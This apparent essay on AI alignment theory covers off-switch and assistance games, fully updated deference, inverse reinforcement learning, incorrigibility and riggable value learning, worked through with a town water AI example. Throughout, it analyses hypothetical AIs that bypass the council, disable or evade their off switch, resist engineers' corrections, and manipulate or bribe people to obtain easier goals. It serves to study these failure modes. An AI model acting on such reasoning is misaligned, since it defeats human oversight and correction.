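In the game, the AI is considering one plan, such as closing the town's old treatment works. It can bypass the council and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the council to either allow it or switch the AI off. The AI aims to do whatever is best for the town but is uncertain whether the plan is good.

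Suppose closing the works is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the council always judges correctly, it allows the plan only when it is good. Waiting for its decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the AI does better by leaving the switch alone.

Now suppose the council errs with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

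0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. The AI becomes less willing to wait as it grows more confident in the plan:

| Chance that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | *e* is below 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | *e* is below 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | *e* is below 0.01 |

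With these payoffs, the AI waits only if it thinks the council is less likely than itself to be wrong. A council that errs one time in twenty could stop an AI that is 90% sure of its plan, but an AI that is 99% sure would bypass it. If the council decided by tossing a coin, *e* would be 0.5 and even the AI that is 60% sure would act at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad. An AI that is certain of the human's preferences gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason not to wait. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

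The researchers also considered people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In this model, a person allows a plan of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means worse judgement. If *β* is 5, the council misjudges a plan worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, but a plan worth +50 or −50 only about once in 22,000. An AI that is 99% sure would therefore overrule the council on the smaller plan and defer to it on the larger one. That would be reassuring if people judged better as the stakes rose, but they may not when the consequences are hard to see, as with a chemical that takes thirty years to cause harm.

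Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed any pattern of AI beliefs and human errors, and found that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studied several kinds of limited human rationality and concluded that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. The coin-tossing council shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough.

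Designers could try to keep the AI permanently unsure, for instance by telling it that residents' reactions are very noisy evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI more willing to wait but, past a certain point, less useful. The AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. It lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from, so designers may find it harder to keep a more versatile AI both useful and willing to wait.

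### When the AI has learned enough

An AI that weighs evidence properly should become less uncertain over time. The water AI might be 60% sure about a plan in its first week and 99% sure about a similar plan ten years later. By then, an ordinary rate of council error would be enough for it to stop waiting.

The water AI might also bypass the council while it is still unsure of the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the AI in their game can learn about the plan only from the human's decision about the switch. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Suppose the water AI is only 60% sure of the plan, but it can disable the switch and study the town for a month, after which it will misjudge the plan with probability *d*. That option is worth 6 − 10*d*. If the council errs 5% of the time and the AI would err only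 1% of the time after its study, waiting for the council is worth 5.5 and disabling the switch is worth 5.9.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI alignment article on the former website Arbital, turns this possibility into a general objection. It describes a hypothetical AI with three candidate utility functions, each with probability one third. For the water AI, these could be cheap water, a full river and steady pressure. The AI starts to pursue cheap water and sees the engineers reaching for the switch. It concludes that cheap water was the wrong goal, which leaves a full river and steady pressure equally likely.

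Suppose a compromise between those two goals would score 5 whichever goal is right. If the AI lets the engineers switch it off, they will run the waterworks with the right goal but less skill than the AI, and will score 7. If these were the only options, the AI would accept shutdown. But it could also evade the switch, find out which goal is right and pursue it with its greater skill, scoring 10. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist the engineers now.

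Designers could not fix this by building an AI that could never find out which goal is right. The AI was willing to accept shutdown only because it expected the engineers to pursue the right goal, and if they do, their behaviour is evidence of what that goal is. If no observation could ever settle the question, the AI would average over its uncertainty. An AI that will always be split 50–50 between river and pressure makes the same choices as one with a fixed utility function that weights the two equally.

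An AI that learns human preferences while it runs can therefore still end up with a fixed model of them. People may have little reason to correct the AI if that model is right. If it is wrong, the AI has the same reason to resist correction as one that started with the wrong goal, and it also has a reason to stop the engineers from repairing its learning rule.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that wants to learn about people's preferences but stops needing people once it has. The AI's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell it to let them switch it off, because they know which colour is right. Instead, it asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

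The essay argues that the same reasoning applies to an AI whose learned values are only 1% or 0.1% wrong. Arbital allows for possible exceptions when the errors are small, because the AI might expect to lose more in a fight with people than the difference in values is worth, or it might pursue a plan that people find good enough not to oppose.

### Stuart Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to the objection, and the essay reports his exchange with Yudkowsky. The essay had claimed that nobody knows how to build an AI that plays an assistance game, because developers train modern AI systems by adjusting neural networks until their behaviour scores well, which gives them no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human goals. Russell thought this was true at most of systems that rely entirely on such training. He pointed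 to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, which also uses an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, but answered that programs like AlphaZero pursue goals defined on a game board or in their sensor readings, and that nobody knew how to make one pursue actual paperclips in the world beyond its webcam.

Russell also rejected the complaint that learning values only moves the problem up a level because someone still has to write the learning rule. He compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do that in their head, but writing down a method and proving that it works is progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. However, he didn't think this helped with shutdown, because an AI with a faulty rule would learn the wrong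 values and act on them.

Russell maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. He said that understanding the proposal requires following the AI's beliefs as they start from a weak distribution over utility functions and gradually converge.

His reply is strongest if the AI initially gives some probability to every utility function that people might have. In Arbital's example, all of the candidates may be wrong, in which case no amount of evidence will lead the AI to the right one. If the right one is among them and the AI interprets behaviour correctly, the evidence will increasingly favour it. Once the AI has learned enough, it will resist being switched off only when that would leave people worse off by their own standards. The dispute is therefore largely about whether designers can give the AI a broad enough set of candidates and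 a correct way to interpret behaviour. Timing also matters, because an AI could become powerful enough to evade its switch before its beliefs have converged.

If the designers had a learning rule that good, they could also apply it to an archive before launch and examine the result before giving the AI any power. The archive would lack any evidence that appeared later.

### An assistant and a human who know different things

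The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber and colleagues removed this assumption and found that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person may do better by not waiting for her to decide whether to switch it off.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that is either of a legacy type or of a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

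| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The person can then refuse on version 1.0 and avoid the crash, which has a payoff of −5.

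Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait for her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the two exchange limited messages can also make the assistant wait less often. If the person can tell the assistant everything she observes, there is a best plan in which it never waits for her. If the assistant can tell her everything it observes, there is a best plan in which it always waits.

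In these games the person gains when the assistant acts alone, because they share the same payoff. The results assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game lasts one step and that the person is rational. Even under these favourable conditions, an AI that serves a person perfectly may sometimes bypass her, so she can't tell from this alone whether it has the wrong goal.

### Building a house together

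For years researchers had tested assistance games mostly on toy problems, such as collecting lemons on a small grid with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in Minecraft, the block-building video game. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each wrong one. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals.

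A standard reinforcement learning method did badly because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network uses the history of play to predict which block belongs in each location and what the human will do next. During training, a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

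The AssistanceZero assistant trained with a simulated human based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. In tests with this simulated human, it built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%, and the human still needed 241 actions.

The researchers then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the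 walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others itself.

This is good evidence that an AI can infer a complicated goal while it helps someone. But the assistant learned how to infer goals during training, before the participants arrived, so its run-time learning still depended on earlier design choices. The goal was also a finished blueprint, which is much simpler than what a person would want after years of reflection. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

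### Learning over many rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an AI who interact over many rounds. In each round, the human has a preference that only she can see. She acts, the AI sees her action and responds, and both see the resulting reward. As they interact, they have to develop a shared code in which her actions show the AI what she wants while also earning reward.

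The researchers compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. Checking every pair quickly becomes impractical, since ten possible preferences and five actions for each player already give about 30 billion pairs. The new algorithms avoid this search and still guarantee, in the long run, about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of the best fixed pair's reward. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

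The pair may fall short of the 63% level at first, but their average shortfall per round shrinks as they play. Ignoring slower-changing factors, halving this shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds, or about four times as many if they start with a shared table that links sequences of human actions to AI strategies.

These guarantees apply when the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, which residents dealing with a water company are unlikely to do. The AI must also see the true reward after every round, but in practice it might see only a complaint or a late payment.

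The guarantees also assume that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. The preferences can change from round to round, so residents might want a full river in May and cheap water in August. But what they want in August can't depend on what the AI did in May. The researchers prove that learning to assist people has fundamental limits when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, for example if high prices in May made residents care more about cost.

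## Why observation alone does not reveal preferences

In all of these assistance games, the designers told the AI in advance how the human chooses. For the off-switch game, they assumed a council that judges perfectly or errs in a known way, and they trained the Minecraft assistant with a simulated builder. An AI that learns about people while it runs also needs a model of how they choose before launch, because what people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it.

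Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose well, apart from random slips. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An AI that allows only for random slips can't use the fact that people often underestimate how long a task will take, so it can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. An AI that instead wrongly assumes he overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing and delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

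The LessWrong post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* describes how an AI that looks for the simplest utility function that explains everything people do will treat their biases as goals. Designers could build the known biases into the AI's model of people, but the AI would still mistake any bias they missed for something people value.

### Preferences and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could infer if it assumed nothing about how well people choose. They call a person's way of choosing a "planner". A planner *p* takes a reward function *R*, which scores actions in each situation, and returns a policy *π*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if

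*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Armstrong and Mindermann supposed that the AI already knows the person's policy, *π*, exactly. It can predict everything the person will do, so it would learn nothing by watching for longer. They then proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns *π*, so any reward function fits the person's behaviour.

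The AI can't protect itself by choosing a cautious action either. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if the worst possible mistake would lose 100 points, then whatever the AI does, its choice is at least 50 points worse than the best one under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Suppose Tom, a clerk at the town hall, always takes the stairs to his office. Three explanations fit:

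| Explanation | How Tom chooses | Score for stairs (lift = 0) | What would serve Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes stairs and is rational | Takes the highest score | +1 | Keeping the stairs open |
| He hates stairs and is perfectly perverse | Takes the lowest score | −1 | Closing the stairs |
| He acts from pure habit | Ignores the scores | 0 | Either |

Observing Tom for longer doesn't show which of the three explanations is right. If he takes the lift one day while carrying a heavy box, the first explanation becomes that he likes the lift when he has a box, the second that he hates the lift when he has a box, and the third that he has a separate habit for boxes. All three still predict everything he does.

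### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

A perfectly perverse clerk sounds absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would work here, using Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of program length that Christiano had considered for picking out a person. They argued that the three odd explanations are among the simplest that fit.

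Suppose the shortest program that predicts Tom's behaviour is a million bits long. Any explanation that fits his behaviour must be about that long or longer, because running its planner on its reward function produces the same predictions. The habit explanation adds to this program only a short instruction to ignore rewards. The other two add a short rule that awards or subtracts a point for doing whatever the program predicts, and a short instruction to seek or avoid points, respectively.

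A sensible explanation also has to specify which of Tom's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need many such details. If they made the sensible explanation 50 bits longer than the odd ones, and each extra bit halved an explanation's probability, the sensible explanation would start out about a thousand trillion times less likely.

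Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove that sensible explanations are longer, partly because "sensible" has no formal definition. They relied on evidence such as cultural differences in how people explain the same behaviour. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single digit. But their argument about opposite preferences doesn't depend on this conjecture. If a planner and a reward function fit Tom, then the reversed planner and reversed reward function also fit him, and describing them takes little more than two extra minus signs. An AI therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to give people what they want or the opposite.

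People nevertheless guess one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions that come from neither observation nor a preference for simplicity. These "normative assumptions" concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. So the theorem allows an AI to learn what people want if it has such assumptions. It needs them whether it has a closed archive of behaviour or live meter readings.

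### Whether asking helps

The water AI could ask Tom whether he likes the stairs, but his answer is also behaviour that the AI has to explain. If he says yes, he may be rational and telling the truth, perverse and saying the opposite of what he wants to say, or acting purely from habit and saying yes to everything. The AI can't infer his preferences from his answer without an assumption that connects what people say to what they want.

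Once designers supply that assumption, interaction can help a great deal, but some ambiguity remains. Suppose the AI knows that Tom usually picks better options and knows exactly how random his slips are. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem showing that, even then, behaviour determines a reward function only up to a "potential", a bonus that a person gains on entering a situation and gives back on leaving it. A point that Tom gains on the landing and loses at his office door doesn't affect his route, so no amount of data about his route can reveal it.

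This may not matter while the building stays the same, but the AI may need to predict what Tom would want in a different one. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward function inferred from observing someone in several environments can carry over to new ones, even if the AI never recovers the exact function, provided the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. An AI that interacts with people can create some of this variety by changing its own behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) explains that a single arrangement is often not enough, because if two players each keep to one policy, the equations for one player's rewards may have no unique solution. The paper therefore aims for a reward function that predicts roughly the same responses as the true one.

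*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a perfectly rational person's action can leave an AI unsure of her goal. Suppose Ruth wants her pipe to run beside the river, and the best place to start digging for that route is the gate. If she wanted it under the road, the gate and the well would be equally good. The AI at first thinks the two routes are equally likely, then sees her start at the gate. She would certainly do that for the river route but only half the time for the road, so the AI's confidence in the river rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. Greater rationality wouldn't raise it further unless she chose where to dig in order to teach the AI.

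Questions can also introduce errors. Suppose a survey makes Ruth choose between more herons on the river and lower bills for poor families, and she cannot compare them. She may choose the herons on Monday and the lower bills on Friday. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), forcing choices like this makes a fully rational person look only partly rational. The AI would then treat her lack of a ranking as a series of mistakes.

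### What a person's mistakes can reveal

If designers know what kinds of mistakes people make, those mistakes can be useful evidence of their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can move towards either of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better.

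How much an AI can learn about people's preferences by observing them depends on what it can assume about them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. It first assumes only that a person's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. In simple repeated choices, an AI can then do well by predicting that the best option is whatever the person chose last. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better the best option is than the others.

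The stronger assumption is that the person's estimates of the options converge on the truth, and that she picks each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. Suppose that, once her estimates have converged, Ruth buys water filter A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If the parameter that governs her randomness is 1, A is worth ln(60/30), or about 0.69, more to her than B, and B is worth ln(30/10), or about 1.10, more than C. The same purchases would not support these numbers under the weaker assumption. Whether an AI can infer more than the weaker assumption allows therefore depends on what its designers can justifiably assume about Ruth.

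### When the assumed model is wrong

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a mistaken assumption can make an AI that learns from people unsafe. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for an assistance game. In Carey's example, the AI knows that people's preferences depend on a fact that is equally likely to be true or false, but its designers may have made a sign error in the formula that turns this fact into rewards.

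For the water AI, the fact might be whether residents object to a new treatment chemical. The old chemical is worth 1. The new one is worth 2 if they don't object and 2 − 52 = −50 if they do. There is a 10% chance that the designers typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the AI scores the new chemical at 2 + 52 = 54 when residents object. The faulty AI uses the new chemical whatever people tell it, and in 5% of cases the result is −50. These cases lower the expected result by 2.5, while the other 95% can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so on average the town is better off without the AI.

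Giving the council an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey. If the AI infers from the council's order to stop that residents object, its faulty formula makes the new chemical look even better. Carey found that the town's expected result would be 0.9 if the designers hard-wired the AI to obey a shutdown order, because people would tell it to use the old chemical and shut it down if it disobeyed. But if the faulty AI can avoid the point at which people can stop it, it will, and the expected result becomes negative again.

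The theorems behind the off-switch game assume that the AI interprets evidence about people correctly, so they don't cover Carey's sign error. That error is deliberately crude, but he argued that a wrong starting distribution over people's preferences could do the same harm. He recommended shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified component rather than on the whole model of human values being right.

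Even small errors in an AI's assumptions about a person can badly distort the preferences it infers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. The paper proves that, for the standard models of human choice, an AI can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate or about how the person's actions affect the world.

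An AI's assumptions about a person determine which differences between reward functions it treats as irrelevant. Suppose the AI assumes that Ruth values a point next year at 0.90 of a point this year. It could add a term to her reward function that subtracts 90 points when she fits a rainwater tank and adds 100 a year later. Under that assumption, the term is worth −90 + 0.90 × 100 = 0, so her behaviour gives the AI no evidence against the term or any multiple of it. But if her true rate is 0.91, the term is worth +1, and a million times the term is worth a million. An AI that planned with her true rate and a reward function containing the larger term might cover her farm in tanks.

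These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate showed that an AI may lose its guarantee of accuracy, but they did not measure how inaccurate it would typically be. They suggested that designers might recover some guarantees by restricting the reward functions the AI considers, as long as the true one is still included. Some mistakes also do no harm. In one common model, an AI can be completely wrong about how random a person's choices are and still rank policies correctly.

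### Supplying the missing assumptions

Designers could try to learn people's biases from data instead of writing them down. Shah and colleagues began by assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption wasn't enough, because someone who seeks a goal in every task looks the same as someone who always avoids its opposite. They therefore added either the assumption that people are close to rational or some tasks where the AI already knows what the person wants.

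When the person's goals in some tasks are known, the method first trains a neural network on those tasks to imitate how she turns goals into actions. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the goals that best explain her behaviour in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested their methods on simulated people who moved around a small grid and had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network made so many planning errors that an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. Better networks might reduce those errors. Designers would still have to know what people wanted in the training tasks, which may be more than the task itself suggests. Volunteers asked to solve a maze, for example, may also want to look clever.

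People can also say when they have made a mistake. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. An AI that learned only from their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats, but a child's complaint could correct that conclusion. However, Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that they may reverse their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. Designers would therefore need a rule for deciding which complaints to believe.

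Another source of evidence is how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet with a hand that only four tens could beat. She may want the money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. She makes the same choice in both cases, although her preferences are opposite. Someone who could see whether she was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell the difference, provided they knew what each part of her thinking represented. A brain scan might therefore contain evidence that a record of behaviour lacks, and this evidence would help a design with a closed archive as much as one that observes people live.

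Armstrong later built a research agenda on this idea. He proposed defining preferences as comparisons that people make in their own mental models, such as thinking that being rich would be better than being poor. The AI would elicit these comparisons with short hypothetical questions, weight them by strength, and combine them into a utility function. It would also use people's preferences about their preferences, so Tom's wish to be less ruled by habit would reduce the weight given to his habits. Armstrong said explicitly that equating preferences with these mental comparisons is a normative assumption that designers choose and that no fact about the world requires.

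One reader objected that nobody knows how to extend such comparisons to unfamiliar cases. For example, a person may value happy conscious experiences without being able to say which physical systems have them. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, and said the problem belonged to the part of his agenda that connects mental concepts to the world.

### Whether there are actual preferences to find

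Another reader questioned whether people have preferences for the AI to recover. On this view, a person is a collection of atoms, and preferences appear only when someone describes those atoms with a particular model. Once designers have chosen the model and the learning procedure, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against, and its task is to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong preferred to say that people have no *consistent* preferences, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

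If they are right, designers have no reference answer to test an AI against, but they can still reject some answers. Armstrong's example is an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Almost everyone would recognise that as a mistake, and would also reject the theory that Tom hates the stairs and climbs them out of perversity. It is harder to judge a case where Tom started taking the stairs by accident, kept doing it from habit, and grew fond of the habit. One reasonable model would count this as a preference for stairs and another would not. The AI could ask Tom which description he prefers, but its designers would still have to decide how much his answer should count.

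## How an AI could influence the preferences it learns

Suppose the designers decide that Tom's answer will determine whether the AI treats him as preferring the stairs or the lift. If he says he prefers the stairs, the AI only has to keep them clear, but if he says he prefers the lift, it has to get an old lift repaired. The AI can choose when to ask him. If it asks just after the lift has trapped somebody, Tom will probably say he prefers the stairs, and the AI will have an easier goal.

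Armstrong (2015) named this problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. An AI that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn others. He listed several ways it could get the answers it preferred. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people were tired, word the question ambiguously, or pick hypothetical cases that lead people towards one conclusion. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

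### When an AI would rather not ask

In Armstrong's example, based on an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an AI is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It thinks the two are equally likely to be right, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake scores 1 if cakes are right, and each death scores 1 if deaths are right. If the AI acts without asking its programmer, its best option is three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, and has no idea what the programmer will say, its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

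Now suppose the AI can predict that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would lead it to bake one cake and score 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it causes three deaths without asking. It goes wrong because its learning rule counts only answers it has heard. However sure it is of what the programmer would say, its values stay at 50–50 until he says it. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some of its score to ask. This AI doesn't make the separate mistake of judging future actions by its present values, which would lead the water AI to skip a useful survey.

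People who reason well about facts don't have this problem. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's forecast will predict rain, and who trusts the forecast, already expects rain. Armstrong proposed the same condition for values. For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

E[ P(*u* is correct | *a*) ] = P(*u* is correct).

He called this "conservation of expected ethics". The AI can still learn a lot, since an answer may move its probability for cakes from 0.5 to 0 or 1. But no action can change the probability it expects to end up with.

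Armstrong found that even this condition wasn't enough. Suppose the AI can make either cakes or something else, and each is equally likely to be the right choice. It can make three of one but only one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected score of 1.5. If it asks, a reliable person will say that the harder one is right, and it will score 1. It therefore avoids asking, although asking leaves the overall probability that cakes are right at 0.5. Armstrong's stronger condition requires the probabilities to balance in the same way given any fact the AI might learn, such as "cakes are easy". He didn't know how to design an AI that meets this condition, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

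He also described a rougher method, which compensates the AI for changes to its goal. When the AI switches from utility function *u* to *v*, its new score becomes

*v* − E(*v* | the switch happens) + E(*u* | the switch fails),

plus a constant left over from earlier switches. Suppose the water AI expects to score 8 if it goes on pursuing cheap water and 3 if the council gives it the goal of a full river. After the switch, its score is the river score minus 3 plus 8, so it expects 8 either way and has no reason to block or encourage the change.

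An AI with this indifference would drain the river the day before the switch to save the town a few pounds, because it gives no weight to what it will value the next day. Armstrong also acknowledged that such an AI might not maintain the equipment people use to change its goal, or might build other AIs without that equipment.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general treatment of AIs that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. It describes a learning process *ρ* by the probability P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) that the process assigns to each reward function *R* after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. Dewey's rule for weighing utility functions has the same form. The paper then examines how much the AI's own actions can affect these probabilities.

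A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the correct reward function depends only on facts outside the AI's control. Let *μ* stand for a possible world, including how it would respond to anything the AI might do. There must be a rule *η* that gives the probability of each reward function in each world, such that

P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ_*μ* P(*R* | *η*, *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*).

The AI's actions can affect how much it learns about which world it is in, but not which reward function is correct in that world.

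The second property concerns averages. After a history *h*, the AI's average reward function is

*e*(*h*) = Σ_*R* P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) × *R*.

A learning process is **unriggable** if, at every point in the run, the expected value of this average,

Σ_*h* P(*h* | past, *π*) × *e*(*h*),

is the same for every policy *π* that the AI could follow from then on. If some policies would shift it, the process is **riggable**.

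The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child will score 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's. Whether the child can influence the result depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
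|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% banker, 50% doctor | 50% banker, 50% doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Certainly banker | Certainly doctor | Riggable |

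If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and the child can discover it by asking either of them.

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't expect to gain by asking one parent rather than the other. But in one of the four possible worlds, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, so the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career is correct. No rule *η* can cover this case, because it would have to give banking a probability of both 1 and 0 in the same world.

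If the child knows that the parents will disagree, asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. The child asks the mother and in effect chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

A riggable learning process can even make an AI accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father scores 1. Yet by the standards of either career, asking the father would have been better. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an AI with an unriggable learning process never gives up reward in this way. They also proved that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the AI to give up reward like this.

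### An unriggable process that the AI can reverse

The AI may still have a reason to interfere with an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an AI will play in a chess game. If it plays white, its reward function gives it a point when white wins, and if it plays black, a point when black wins. Before the toss, the AI can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. If it then played white, it would get a point when black won.

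The coin is fair, so each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the AI makes the swap. The process is therefore unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. It will then try to lose, even though its designers wanted it to try to win.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also proved that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, that gives the same average reward function after every history. An AI's best policy depends only on these averages, so it is the same under both processes.

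For the parents who answer independently, the matching process uses these reward functions, where *B* is the banker's and *D* is the doctor's:

- 1.5*B* − 0.5*D* if both parents would say banker
- 1.5*D* − 0.5*B* if both would say doctor
- 0.5*B* + 0.5*D* if they would disagree

A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father agrees. The average of the first and third functions is *B*, the function the child would have learned from the original process.

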